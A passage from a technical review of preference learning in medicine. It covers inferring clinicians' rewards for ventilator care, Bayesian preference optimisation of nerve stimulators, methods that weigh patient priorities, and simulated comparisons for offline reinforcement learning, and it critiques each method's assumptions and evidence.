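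The program starts with some weights, trains a policy on them and calculates how probable the clinicians' decisions would be under that policy. It then changes the weights slightly and repeats the process, favouring weights that make the decisions more probable. The seven weights add up to 1, so equal weights would be 0.14 each.

| Part of the reward | Inferred weight |
|---|---|
| Heart rate, breathing rate and blood acidity within range | 0.26 |
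| Penalty for sharp changes in these measurements | 0.06 |
| Taking the patient off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| Keeping the patient off it | 0.12 |
| Penalty for being off it when oxygen measures are out of range | 0.08 |
| Keeping the patient on it | 0.28 |
| Penalty for putting the patient on it | 0.02 |

Yu and colleagues concluded that clinicians care most about keeping vital signs stable and avoiding extra hours on the ventilator. But their printed formula adds the sixth term, for time on the ventilator, to the reward instead of subtracting it. If their program did the same, the term with the largest weight rewards keeping patients on the ventilator, the opposite of their conclusion.

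The inferred weights hardly improved the predictions over equal weights. On 141 admissions kept for testing, the resulting policy matched the clinicians' combined action 53.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for equal weights. Three random sets of weights matched only 14% to 24% of the time, so the weights matter, but two quite different sets explained the decisions about equally well.

For the ventilator alone, the match was 99.7%, but a rule that always repeats the previous step could do as well. The test admissions average about 1,065 ten-minute steps, so if a patient goes on the ventilator once and comes off once, that rule is right 99.8% of the time. Yu, Ren and Dong (2020) also exceeded 99% in *Supervised-actor-critic reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, using an ordinary algorithm that did not infer a reward.

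### The assumption of near-optimal care

Like the Bradley-Terry model, the formula for P(a | s) allows for random mistakes but not for mistakes that clinicians share. Yu and colleagues called the recorded treatments "presumably optimal", but Prasad, Cheng and colleagues had earlier called treatments in the same database "sub-optimal" in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation* (2017), noting that physicians are often slow to recognise that a patient is ready to come off the ventilator. If doctors regularly wait a day longer than necessary, inverse reinforcement learning will infer that the extra day is valuable.

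Collecting more records of the same kind cannot correct this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that any reward can explain any behaviour, given a suitable assumption about how the person turns goals into actions. A doctor who removes breathing tubes late may value caution and act on it perfectly, or may want tubes out early but be slow to see when patients are ready. Choosing the simplest explanation does not help, because some absurd explanations are just as simple, such as that the doctor wants the opposite of good care and always fails to achieve it. Researchers therefore need an assumption about the doctor's competence that does not come from the behaviour.

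In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) assumed that clinicians' decisions are better when they agree with those of their colleagues. From records of patients with sepsis or low blood pressure, they inferred a reward, removed the half of the treatment courses that departed most from it, and inferred the reward again. This can filter out one doctor's unusual mistakes, but if most doctors wait too long, it may also filter out those who act in time.

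Practice also varies between hospitals. Small breaths improve outcomes in acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung injury. Knighton, Kean and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-factorial barriers and facilitators to high adherence to lung-protective ventilation*, studied 17 intensive-care units in one hospital system and found that the share of ventilated patients who started on small breaths ranged from 21% to 80% by site. Yet staff interviewed at three of the units described small breaths as standard practice. Several people can also make the decisions recorded for one patient. According to *Clinical practice, decision-making, and use of clinical decision support systems*, nurses are most likely to lead decisions about readiness for weaning, while physicians are most likely to lead decisions about the initial settings. A single reward inferred from all these decisions therefore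 mixes the priorities and habits of everyone who made them.

### A bandit that learns a clinician's style

Another approach is to learn each clinician's preferences while the system is in use. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning*. They use a contextual bandit, an algorithm that observes a situation, picks one of several options and learns from the feedback on that option. Unlike full reinforcement learning, it does not plan for how its choice will change the next situation.

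Each of the 12 arms of the bandit in this system is a type of clinician preference, such as making small changes, protecting the lungs first or waiting when data are insufficient, rather than a ventilator setting. A team of language models reads the patient's measurements and proposes settings, guided by the clinician's learned preferences. A fixed program checks the proposal for safety, and the clinician accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the system revises the part the clinician objected to.

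A cycle ends when the clinician accepts a proposal. One of the language models then summarises the clinician's apparent preferences from that cycle, and the bandit updates its estimates. For example, if the clinician rejects a plan to change both oxygen and PEEP but accepts a slight reduction in oxygen, the system might give more weight to small changes. Li's team does not give the formula for this update.

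The researchers replayed 1,309 records with 7,447 ventilator-setting entries, and the system predicted the next settings clinicians had recorded. Experts also rated its proposals in 100 cycles on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the results with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the language model.

| Version | Prediction error | Acceptability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 0.343 | 2.75 | 2.43 |
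| System without waveform images | 0.145 | 3.69 | 4.26 |
| System without preferences | 0.128 | 3.81 | 4.32 |
| Full system | 0.102 | 4.09 | 4.46 |

Learned preferences accounted for 0.28 points of the 1.34-point gain in acceptability over GPT-5.2 alone. Images of the patient's pressure and airflow made a bigger difference. Li and colleagues also report that clinicians needed fewer rounds to reach an acceptable plan, but the evidence is a downward trend for one clinician over 100 cycles. The system may have learned that clinician's style, or the clinician may have become less critical.

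No patient received the system's settings, so the replay could not show how anyone would have responded to them.

Clinicians' acceptance of advice is also weak evidence that the advice benefits patients. Vizcaychipi, Karbing and colleagues tested the Beacon Caresystem in a randomised trial and analysed 112 patients (*Evaluation of decision support to wean patients from mechanical ventilation*, 2024). Clinicians followed 88% of its advice, took no action on 9% and moved at least one setting in the opposite direction for 3%. Patients in the advice group had fewer episodes of low oxygen. But the median time from joining the trial to successful removal of the breathing tube was 6.3 days with advice and 7.0 days without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial stopped early with less than half the planned number of patients, so it could have missed a real benefit.

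### Treating overrides as preferences

A clinician who overrides a recommendation and does something else also produces a preference pair, made up of the action taken and the one rejected. In April 2026, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, proposed using such pairs as training data. They had long-term care in mind, for conditions such as heart failure. Their model uses three variables: the patient's state s, the organisational context c, which includes how the clinic is paid, and the clinician's capability κ. Capability lies between 0 and 1 and can differ for each kind of decision. If the system recommends r and the clinician chooses a′,

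P(a′ preferred to r) = σ(β(κ) × (R(s, a′, c) − R(s, r, c))), where β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ.

R is the reward and σ is the logistic function. Suppose β₀ is 0.5, β₁ is 2 and the reward for the clinician's alternative is higher by 1. A clinician with a capability of 0.9 then has a 91% probability of preferring the alternative, compared with 71% for a clinician with a capability of 0.2.

InstructGPT's reward model had no such variable for the competence of its labellers, although they often disagreed. Singh and colleagues illustrate why competence matters with 50 clinicians who receive correct advice to start a heart-failure drug. Thirty-five lack the confidence to start it and refer the patient to a cardiologist, while the other 15, who are experienced, accept the advice. A system that counts every choice equally will come to rate the drug as a poor option and stop recommending it, which the researchers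 call suppression bias. The right response is to keep the recommendation and help the 35 clinicians carry it out.

The method gives capable clinicians more influence. The factor β appears both in the formula and as a weight in training, so when the two options have equal rewards, each choice pulls on the reward in proportion to β². If the experienced clinicians have a capability of 0.9 and the others 0.2, the pull is 15 × 2.3² = 79 towards the drug and 35 × 0.9² = 28 against it. If β₁ is 0.25 instead of 2, the totals are 7.9 and 10.6, and the stronger pull is against the drug. The correction therefore works only if the designers set β₁ high enough to give experience sufficient weight.

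The formula also treats low capability as random error. Under this assumption, if the drug is better, even the least capable clinician should reject it less than half the time, yet all 35 rejected it. Their shared reluctance would then be a systematic error, and a lower β can reduce its influence but cannot represent it.

Capability is hard to estimate too. The system rates clinicians by how well its current reward model predicts their choices, then retrains that model with more weight on those who score well. A clinician who is right when most colleagues are wrong will therefore look incapable. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose checking the reward against patients' outcomes, which would require correcting for confounding. Their ideas came from work on a deployed system, but they report no test of the method on data and describe validation as "underway".

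### One override with four possible causes

Suppose a system recommends lowering a patient's tidal volume from 8 to 6 ml per kg, and the clinician leaves it at 8. The recorded chart, advice and decision are the same in each of the following cases.

| Cause | What happened | What the system should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Better knowledge | A blood test that is not yet in the chart shows dangerous acidity | Include the test result in the patient's state, and favour larger breaths when the blood is this acidic |
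| Habit | The clinician trained with larger breaths and rarely uses smaller ones | Give this clinician's choices of tidal volume less weight |
| Local constraint | Too few staff are on duty to make the follow-up adjustments | Keep the reward unchanged, record the staffing and suggest a plan the unit can carry out |
| Error | The clinician overlooked signs of ARDS | Keep the recommendation and point out the signs |

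In all four cases, a system that treats every override as a preference learns that 8 is better than 6 for patients with similar charts. This is partly right in the first case, but even there the system would apply it to patients whose blood is not acidic.

These causes occur in practice. Knighton and colleagues cite earlier studies in which clinicians recognised ARDS late or considered staffing inadequate for small breaths. In their own interviews, going back to earlier methods came up more often among staff at the unit that used small breaths least.

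Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types: missing information, genuine disagreement, workflow problems, institutional rules and lack of capability. An expert's occasional slip fits none of these. The system could easily mistake it for genuine disagreement and give it extra weight because the expert is highly capable.

Other evidence can help separate the causes. If a clinician refuses small breaths for many patients, habit is a more likely cause than special knowledge. Comparing colleagues can reveal one person's habit, but not a habit the whole unit shares. The software in Knighton's hospitals requires respiratory therapists to give a reason whenever they reject an instruction, although a busy therapist may pick whichever reason is quickest to enter.

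How often staff follow advice also depends on the type of request. In *An alert tool to promote lung protective ventilation*, staff followed 65% of recommendations for patients already on a computerised protocol, but only 14% of alerts urging them to start using one. A system that treated the 14% figure as clinical judgement would conclude that the protocol suits few patients.

### When advice trains the adviser

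Once clinicians use a system, its advice influences the decisions it later learns from. Suppose 60% of clinicians would keep a certain kind of patient on the ventilator for another day, and 40% would remove the tube. The system learns to recommend waiting, and half of the second group follow its advice, so 80% now wait. Although nobody has learned anything new about the patients, the score gap in favour of waiting under the Bradley-Terry model grows from log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 to log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and the retrained system recommends waiting with much more confidence.

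The problem is worse if the system stops offering an option, because clinicians can no longer accept or reject it and the system collects no evidence that dropping it was a mistake. Singh and colleagues warn that overrides may then become rare and the system may appear to work well while it fails a small group of patients. They suggest occasionally testing recommendations that the system now ranks low.

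Outcome data can also be part of the loop. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe ARDS after a stem-cell transplant. Doctors reserve ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. The transplant patients do not receive ECMO and die, and the model, retrained on these outcomes, predicts 0%. Conversely, if a model correctly warns of septic shock and doctors prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm, and retraining could teach the model to give fewer warnings.

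Retraining the system on old data as well as new is a partial remedy. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study of hospital records in which repeated updates could produce more false positives even while a standard measure of accuracy looked stable. Retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. The full history includes decisions from before the system existed, but it also includes outdated practice. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* points out that after a sudden change, such as a drug safety alert, there may be no earlier data that reflect the new practice.

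Hospitals could also keep some decisions free of the system's influence, for instance by asking clinicians to enter their own choice before they see the recommendation. This would show what clinicians prefer, but not whether patients do better with the advice. To measure that, Balcarcel and colleagues suggest trials that randomly assign whole units or hospitals to work with or without the model. Such trials can take several years, and by then the model may be out of date.

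## Nerve stimulation and chronic pain: the patient as judge

A patient with an implanted nerve stimulator can try one setting, switch to another and say which is better, sometimes within minutes. If the new setting is worse, the patient can usually switch back. Few other treatments allow comparisons so similar to the ones raters make between two replies from a language model. Patients on ventilators, for example, usually cannot compare settings, so researchers try to infer preferences from clinicians' decisions.

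A spinal cord stimulator sends electrical pulses through electrodes next to the spinal cord. Doctors first used this kind of stimulation to treat chronic pain in 1967, and researchers are now also testing whether it can restore some movement after paralysis. A setting specifies which electrodes are active and the strength (amplitude), number per second (frequency) and length (pulse width) of the pulses. *Optimization of Spinal Cord Stimulation Using Bayesian Preference Learning and Its Validation* (Zhao, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of possible settings for a 16-electrode device in the trillions. Newer pain stimulators offer more choices than clinicians can efficiently explore in ordinary programming sessions, according to *An optimization framework for targeted spinal cord stimulation* (Mirzakhalili, Rogers and Lempka, 2023).

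### Choosing the next comparison

Preferential Bayesian optimisation searches for the patient's favourite setting and uses the answers so far to choose each new comparison. It repeats four steps:

1. A statistical model estimates how good each setting is for this patient, including settings the patient has never tried, and how uncertain each estimate is.
2. A rule uses these estimates to pick two settings.
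3. The patient tries both and chooses one.
4. The model updates its estimates, and the process returns to step 2.

The version in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Deep Stimulus Encoding in Visual Prostheses* (Granley, Chalk and colleagues, 2023) gives every setting a hidden value g and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = Φ(g(A) − g(B)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The values follow a Gaussian process, a model in which similar settings tend to have similar values.

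Suppose a patient can choose between five frequencies. Before the first answer, the model estimates the value of each frequency as 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between two values is 0.5 if the frequencies are 20 Hz apart, and it halves with each further 20 Hz. The patient then compares 40 Hz with 80 Hz and prefers 40 Hz. The table shows the updated model.

| Frequency | Estimated value | Chance of beating 40 Hz | Standard deviation of that chance |
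|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Hz | +0.19 | 45% | 28 points |
| 40 Hz | +0.38 | – | – |
| 60 Hz | 0.00 | 39% | 27 points |
| 80 Hz | −0.38 | 29% | 25 points |
| 100 Hz | −0.19 | 36% | 30 points |

One answer has also changed the estimates for 20 and 100 Hz, which the patient has not tried.

Granley's team picks a "champion", the setting with the highest estimate, and a "challenger", the setting whose chance of beating the champion is most uncertain. Here the next comparison would be 40 Hz against 100 Hz. A chance can be even without being uncertain. If two settings were already known to be equally good, the chance would be 50% with no uncertainty, and comparing them again would add no information.

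Zhao's team instead based its rule on the estimated value plus a multiple of its standard deviation. With a multiple of one, the best untried frequency in the example is 20 Hz, at 0.19 + 0.98 = 1.17, while 100 Hz reaches 0.79. This rule picks settings closer to those that already look good.

### Why dozens of answers can be enough

A reward model for a chatbot has to score any reply to any prompt, and in Gao's experiments such models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A stimulator's model covers one patient and perhaps two parameters, frequency and pulse width. It also needs to be accurate only for the best settings, because nobody needs to know which of two bad settings is worse.

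Ten frequencies and ten pulse widths give 100 settings. Six yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 64 possibilities, so finding the best setting takes at least seven answers, even if the patient never errs. Real patients do make mistakes, which can push the number into the dozens. Each extra parameter with ten levels multiplies the number of settings by ten, and Granley and colleagues note that Bayesian optimisation typically works only with fewer than 30 parameters.

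The saving depends on the assumption that a patient likes neighbouring settings about equally, which *Batch Bayesian optimization design for optimizing a neurostimulator* also makes. If a small change in frequency can turn relief into discomfort, the model's predictions for untried settings will be wrong. How quickly a patient's preference changes between neighbouring settings is hard to learn from a few answers. Granley and colleagues fixed this rate in advance, using 600 random comparisons from each of 10 other simulated patients.

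### Results in people with implants

Zhao and colleagues used the method with five people who had long-standing spinal injuries and complete paralysis below the injury, aiming for movement rather than pain relief. Clinicians first chose the electrodes using muscle recordings and the participants' responses. The algorithm then searched over frequency and pulse width, while participants adjusted the amplitude themselves.

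Participants used one setting a day at home, without knowing its frequency or pulse width, and did leg exercises while using it. Each evening they compared it with the previous day's setting. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than ratings because people's use of a rating scale tends to drift over time. Clinicians could reprogram the stimulator only at visits 30 to 45 days apart, so the algorithm had to choose a whole batch of settings at once. A typical batch for movement had six new settings and three that had worked well before. The settings were scheduled so that participants compared the most promising ones with each other and with all the rest.

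The models correctly predicted 71.5% of the answers that the researchers had held back from training, and 65.6% of answers from a separate test at the end of the search. Guessing would give 50%. The 65.6% figure is a better estimate of accuracy in practical use, because the held-back answers came from the same months as the training data. The models' predictions also correlated with performance on a movement task, so participants were probably judging more than comfort. Several aspects of their quality of life improved during the trial, but all five received both stimulation and preference-based tuning, so it is impossible to say what the tuning contributed.

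Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, gave the patient a narrower role. They wanted to activate one leg muscle at a time in a single paraplegic patient and measured success by the muscles' electrical activity. The patient and the therapists rated only safety. After 132 initial trials with familiar settings, the team ran 504 more over a month, 441 of them with settings the algorithm recommended. Control improved for seven of eight muscle groups. Three of the recommended settings were rated unsafe because they caused large leg movements, but they caused no pain or injury.

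That is a rate of 0.7%, but the algorithm's safety rule is weaker than this suggests. It allows a setting if the estimated safety score plus two standard deviations reaches the threshold, so under the model, a setting that only just qualifies has about a 2% chance of being safe. A cautious rule would subtract the two standard deviations instead. The rate is probably low in large part because the researchers restricted the search to electrode combinations that clinicians already considered reasonable. Wei and colleagues warn that their method may make more unsafe choices on an unexplored problem.

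*A recommender for the management of chronic pain* (Tchrakian, Zayats and colleagues, 2023) tested a system that learns from patients' reports instead of comparisons. Twenty-one people who already had spinal cord stimulators answered questions about pain, sleep, mood and activity roughly once a day. A contextual bandit, the type of algorithm in Li's ventilator system, predicted which of a patient's previously used settings would help most and sent a recommendation to the patient's phone.

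Over 6 to 13 weeks, 18 patients improved compared with an equally long period beforehand, 1 stayed the same and 2 got worse. But improvement meant either less pain or a better quality of life, so a patient with more pain counted as improved if most of the other measures got better. On a stricter measure, the time spent in better or worse overall states, 6 improved, 3 got worse and 12 stayed the same. The study had no separate control group, and the analysis did not cover whether patients had followed the recommendations.

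Other work on pain is smaller or earlier. *Personalizing Dual-Target Cortical Stimulation with Bayesian Parameter Optimization* describes one woman with pain after a stroke. Her relief and preferences varied greatly with the settings, some of which caused twitching, numbness or difficulty speaking. *Telefitting Spinal Cord Stimulation (SCS) for Pain* is a feasibility study of remote tuning in ten people.

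Evidence is broader for deep brain stimulation, which sends pulses to targets inside the brain, mainly to treat Parkinson's disease. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* (Souei, Ur Rehman and colleagues, 2026) reviews 239 studies of AI methods, few of which resemble preference learning. None of the systems had reached routine clinical use. Only 4 of the 27 studies on choosing settings tested their system on patients from another institution. In one encouraging result, settings chosen with machine learning reduced symptoms of dystonia, a movement disorder, by 74.9%, compared with 63.3% for settings chosen by experts.

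### Simulated sight

Visual implants are a much harder problem, and the preference studies on them have not yet involved blind patients. Fauvel and Chalk's 2022 study used sighted people viewing simulations of prosthetic vision, and Granley and colleagues used simulated patients.

Their simulated retinal implant has 225 electrodes, each with its own frequency, amplitude and pulse duration. That makes 675 numbers, and the best values change with every image. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to convert images into pulses, given 13 numbers that describe the patient, such as the implant's exact position. The patient's comparisons are needed only to find those 13 numbers. In each comparison, the patient sees the results of two candidate sets of numbers and picks the better one.

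In the simulations, this quickly improved the restored vision, even with noisy answers and a partly wrong model of the eye. But a program calculated what each patient would see and which result that patient would choose. Real patients have to learn to interpret what they see, and their preferences may change as they learn.

### When the best setting changes

With deep brain stimulation, tremor and slowness of movement respond within a couple of minutes, but walking can't be assessed for an hour, according to *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson's disease*. Its protocol allows four minutes for a setting to take effect and one minute for each measurement. Comparing two settings on tremor and slowness thus takes about 12 minutes, but adding walking extends it to more than two hours. A patient who chooses after ten minutes may pick a setting that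 makes walking worse. The paper also notes that asking patients has an advantage, because their preferences can reflect side effects that are difficult to measure.

Patients' preferences also change. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* likens the procedure to "trying on glasses" and warns that their conditions and needs evolve. A tingling that bothers someone on the first day may go unnoticed a month later, and a setting that at first brought relief may lose its effect.

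A model that gives old and new answers equal weight adjusts slowly when a patient's condition changes. Suppose setting A wins 30 of its first 40 comparisons with setting B, but after a change in the patient's condition, B starts to win three times out of four. The totals would be even only after another 40 comparisons, so at one a day the patient would spend 40 days on the wrong setting. Giving old answers less weight would speed this up, but the model would then have less data to work with. Zhao's team retested successful settings every month, which could reveal such a change.

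Retesting cannot reveal a harm that the patient has not felt yet. Patients, like ChatGPT's users, can approve of something that conflicts with their later interests. Longer trials of each setting reduce this risk but give up the method's main advantage. If each setting needs a week, a year provides only 51 comparisons between consecutive weeks, and the patient's condition may change in the meantime.

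### Asking what matters instead of which treatment

Many treatments for chronic pain take months, and each patient goes through only one course, so patients cannot compare treatments from experience. Researchers can instead ask patients which outcomes matter to them and use other patients' data to predict which treatment will produce those outcomes.

*Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes such a method, designed around BEST, a US trial of treatments for chronic low back pain expected to enroll at least 600 people. BEST randomly assigns each patient to one of four treatments. Depending on how they respond, patients then continue that treatment, add a second or switch. They also answer 12 either-or questions about hypothetical outcomes, rank three outcomes by importance and rate their satisfaction with the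 latest treatment.

The method assumes that each patient has a hidden weight for each outcome, and that these weights add up to 1. A patient's utility is the weighted sum of the outcomes. One model estimates the weights from the questionnaires, another predicts the outcomes of each treatment, and the policy picks the treatment with the highest expected utility.

Suppose two patients have the same prognosis. On scales from 0 to 10, where higher is better, treatment A would give either of them 7 for pain, 5 for enjoyment of life and 4 for activity. Treatment B would give 5, 5 and 7.

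| Patient's weights (pain, enjoyment, activity) | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 4.8 | 6.2 |

The first patient should receive A and the second B. If a treatment had to be clearly better on every outcome to be preferred, A and B would have been incomparable for both patients.

The questionnaires leave some doubt about the weights. If a third patient has a 60% chance of resembling the first and a 40% chance of resembling the second, the expected utility is 5.52 for A and 5.72 for B, so the standard policy chooses B. Zitovsky and colleagues also offer a policy that picks the treatment most likely to be best, which here is A. Another policy guards against the worst case and chooses B, because B's utility cannot fall below 5.4. The doctor and patient would still have to decide which policy to follow.

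Separating the two models requires the strong assumption that, once the questionnaires and medical history are known, a patient's hidden priorities have no further effect on the outcomes. The assumption fails if, for example, people who care most about activity also exercise more, and the questionnaires do not fully capture how much they care.

Zitovsky and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients modelled on BEST. The table shows the average gain in utility over the trial's random assignment, on a scale from 0 to 10.

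| Basis for choosing treatments | 600 patients | 4,800 patients |
|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.190 | 0.303 |
| Weights estimated from questionnaires | 0.177 | 0.288 |
| Equal weights for everyone | 0.171 | 0.277 |
| Final satisfaction rating alone | 0.116 | 0.341 |

With about as many patients as BEST expects, estimating individual weights added only 0.006 points over treating everyone's priorities as equal. With 4,800 patients, using the satisfaction rating worked best, even better than using the true weights, because every method still has to estimate the treatments' effects. The simulated ratings also depended directly on each patient's weighted outcomes, and real ratings may not. In simulations with longer courses of treatment, using satisfaction worked worst. The researchers advise against relying on momentary satisfaction, since it could favour short-term comfort over lasting benefit.

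### Benefit against side effects

Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, consider two outcomes, benefit F and a side-effect score S, where a higher S is better for the patient. Their utility is

U = Φ(H) × F + (1 − Φ(H)) × S.

The method estimates the number H from a questionnaire, which has ten questions in the simulations. The function Φ turns H into a weight between 0 and 1. At H = 0 both outcomes count equally, and a higher H gives more weight to benefit.

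One of their examples concerns epilepsy drugs, which can prevent seizures but also dull the mind. Suppose drug A scores 9 for seizure control and 4 for mental clarity, and drug B scores 6 and 8. A patient in the suburbs has to stay free of seizures to keep driving, and has an H of 1, which gives benefit a weight of 0.84. For this patient, A scores 8.2 and B scores 6.3. A student in a city with good public transport has the same prognosis but an H of −1, which gives benefit a weight of 0.16. For the student, A scores 4.8 and B scores 7.7. If the student later moves to the suburbs, their answers may change, so patients retake the questionnaire at each stage of treatment.

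In simulations with two treatments, the method chose the better one for 87% of patients when it learned from 300 people and for 97% when it learned from 1,000. An earlier method did so for 71% and 77%. In simulations of two stages with three treatments each, the method chose correctly at both stages for 82% to 94% of patients.

These tests do not cover the situation in the epilepsy example. In the two-treatment simulation, the researchers constructed the outcomes so that the best treatment depended only on patients' clinical characteristics, whatever their preferences. The finished policy is a decision tree that also sorts patients by clinical characteristics. Preferences affect the utilities that the tree learns from, but two patients with identical characteristics and opposite priorities would receive the same drug. Zhong and Wang note that the tree could use other observed data. It would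 need the driver's and the student's questionnaire answers to treat them differently.

### When patient and clinician disagree

Patients and clinicians can also weigh the same outcomes differently. Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, cite a study of cholesterol-lowering drugs in which both groups considered six features. After the risk of liver damage, patients cared most about how they would take the drug and how often. Clinicians ranked those two features last.

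PiPrO keeps the two views separate. A neural network produces one score from a description of the case as patients or their community would see it, and another from a description for physicians. It then combines them:

combined score = α × community score + (1 − α) × physician score.

Suppose a positive score favours a monthly injection and a negative score favours a daily tablet. Two patients have the same prognosis, and the physician score is −0.5 for both. One often forgets tablets and has a community score of +2, while the other fears needles and has a community score of −2. With α at 0.5, the combined scores are +0.75 and −1.25, so the first patient gets the injection and the second gets the tablet. With α at 0.1, the combined scores are −0.25 and −0.65, so both get the tablet.

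The method uses reinforcement learning to set α, based on how well its predictions agree with each group's labels. Templin and colleagues tested it on 10,000 artificial cases, in which it had to predict outcomes such as whether a patient would take a medicine as prescribed. They added random errors to the community labels and a bias to the physician labels. More errors in the community labels moved α towards the physicians, and a stronger physician bias moved it towards the community.

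The learned α was not always the most accurate. Prediction error was lowest with α between about 0.4 and 0.6, but when only one group's labels were unreliable, the method moved α close to 0 or 1. In a run where neither group's labels had any added errors or bias, α still rose almost to 1, favouring the community even though both groups' labels were equally reliable.

Reliability is a sensible basis for α when the disagreement is about a fact, such as how often a drug damages the liver, but a poor one when it is about how much a monthly injection would bother the patient. PiPrO uses one α for every case, so a hospital could not give physicians more influence over the first question and patients more influence over the second.

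## Choosing comparisons when treatments cannot be tried out

A developer who needs another comparison can have a language model write two more replies, and a patient with a nerve stimulator can try two more settings. But a hospital cannot give a patient with sepsis two experimental treatments to see which looks better. It could instead ask clinicians to compare records of past treatment, although Tan and colleagues point out that such comparisons are costly and hard to collect in large numbers.

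Some researchers ask experts about computer-simulated courses of treatment. Others adapt direct preference optimisation (DPO) to recorded sequences of actions.

### Asking about simulated courses

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method called Sim-OPRL. It learns a simulator from records and asks an expert to compare the courses that the simulator generates:

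1. Five patient models learn from the records how a patient's state changes after each action. Each trains on a different random sample, so their predictions differ most where the records are thin.
2. Five reward models train on the comparisons collected so far. For each one, the program finds the policy that scores best in the simulator, after subtracting a penalty wherever the patient models disagree.
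3. The program simulates courses under these five policies and picks the pair for which the reward models' predicted preferences differ most.
4. The expert chooses the better course, and the process returns to step 2.

The final policy maximises the predicted reward minus a penalty for disagreement among the reward models and another for disagreement among the patient models. The method therefore asks more questions where it is uncertain about what the expert wants, and fewer where it is uncertain about how patients respond.

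Step 3 considers only policies that might be the best. Asking an expert which of two dangerous doses is worse would improve the reward model, but it would not help to choose a treatment.

Simulation can also provide comparisons that are missing from the records. In the smallest test, a problem with five states, every recorded course passed through the same harmful state, so comparing records revealed little about the harm. The simulator could generate a course that avoided this state. Sim-OPRL found a good policy after 4 comparisons, whereas choosing the most uncertain pairs of recorded courses took 30.

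### What the guarantee requires

Pace and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learned policy falls short of the best one by no more than the sum of two errors. The simulator's error shrinks as the number of recorded steps grows, and the reward's error shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. If the acceptable shortfall is ε and the simulator accounts for ε_T of it, the number of comparisons needed is proportional to

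1 / (ε − ε_T)².

Suppose the acceptable shortfall is 20 points. If the simulator's error rises from 10 points to 15, the expert has to answer four times as many questions. If the error reaches 20 points, the theorem's guarantee no longer holds, however many questions the expert answers.

The proof assumes that the method can represent the true patient dynamics, the true reward and the best policy. It also assumes that rewards are bounded, that the expert's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the records cover the states and treatments the best policy would lead to. In practice, researchers must set the penalty sizes by hand because they cannot calculate the values the theorem requires.

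Medical records can break these assumptions undetected. Doctors give more drugs to sicker patients, so if the records omit severity, all five patient models may learn that a life-saving drug is harmful. Their predictions will then agree, so the method will apply no penalty. The expert cannot correct the mistake either, because any clinician would prefer a simulation in which the patient survives without the drug to one in which the patient dies after receiving it. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of learned patient simulators, concludes that a wrong simulator can amplify bias and that policies derived from simulators need testing on new patients.

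### How many questions it saves

The table shows how many comparisons each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 0-to-100 scale. The last column is for a method that could try new actions in the test environment, which a hospital could not do with patients.

| Test | Recorded courses, random pairs | Recorded courses, most uncertain pairs | Sim-OPRL | New actions allowed |
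|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-state problem | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid with obstacles | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Maze of four rooms | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Running robot | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis | Not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The sepsis test used a simulator with 1,440 possible patient states, defined by heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen, glucose and whether the patient has diabetes. At each of up to 20 steps, the policy decides whether to give antibiotics, a vasopressor and ventilation. Sim-OPRL had no access to the simulator's rules, so it had to learn its own version from 10,000 recorded courses of treatment. If a clinician took five minutes over each comparison, Sim-OPRL would need about 19 hours of their time, and the best method that uses only recorded courses would need more than 53. With Sim-OPRL, the clinician would also read invented courses instead of real patients' records,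 which protects privacy.

In this test, however, a program answered the 225 questions in place of a clinician, using the simulator's true reward of +1 if the patient survived and −1 if not. The result shows how quickly the method can recover a simple, known goal. Real clinicians would be less consistent and have more complicated goals.

The records were also unusually good, because they came from a nearly optimal policy with some random variation and included everything that determined how a patient would respond. In the running robot task, Sim-OPRL needed 30 comparisons when the records came from fairly skilled policies and 50 when they came from random movement.

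Choosing pairs more carefully can also make recorded courses more useful. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains several models to estimate the value of each recorded course and chooses pairs on which the models disagree about the difference in value. Suppose one model values courses A and B at 8 and 5, and another values them at 4 and 6. The first puts A ahead by 3 and the second puts B ahead by 2, so the expert's answer will show which model is closer. If the second model had given 5 and 2, both would put A ahead by 3, and the answer would not help choose between them. OPRIDE achieved good results with as few as ten comparisons on simulated robot-arm tasks. Because it uses only recorded courses, it cannot show an expert a course that never happened, but this also prevents it from asking about combinations of treatments that no patient received.

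### Why DPO does not carry over unchanged

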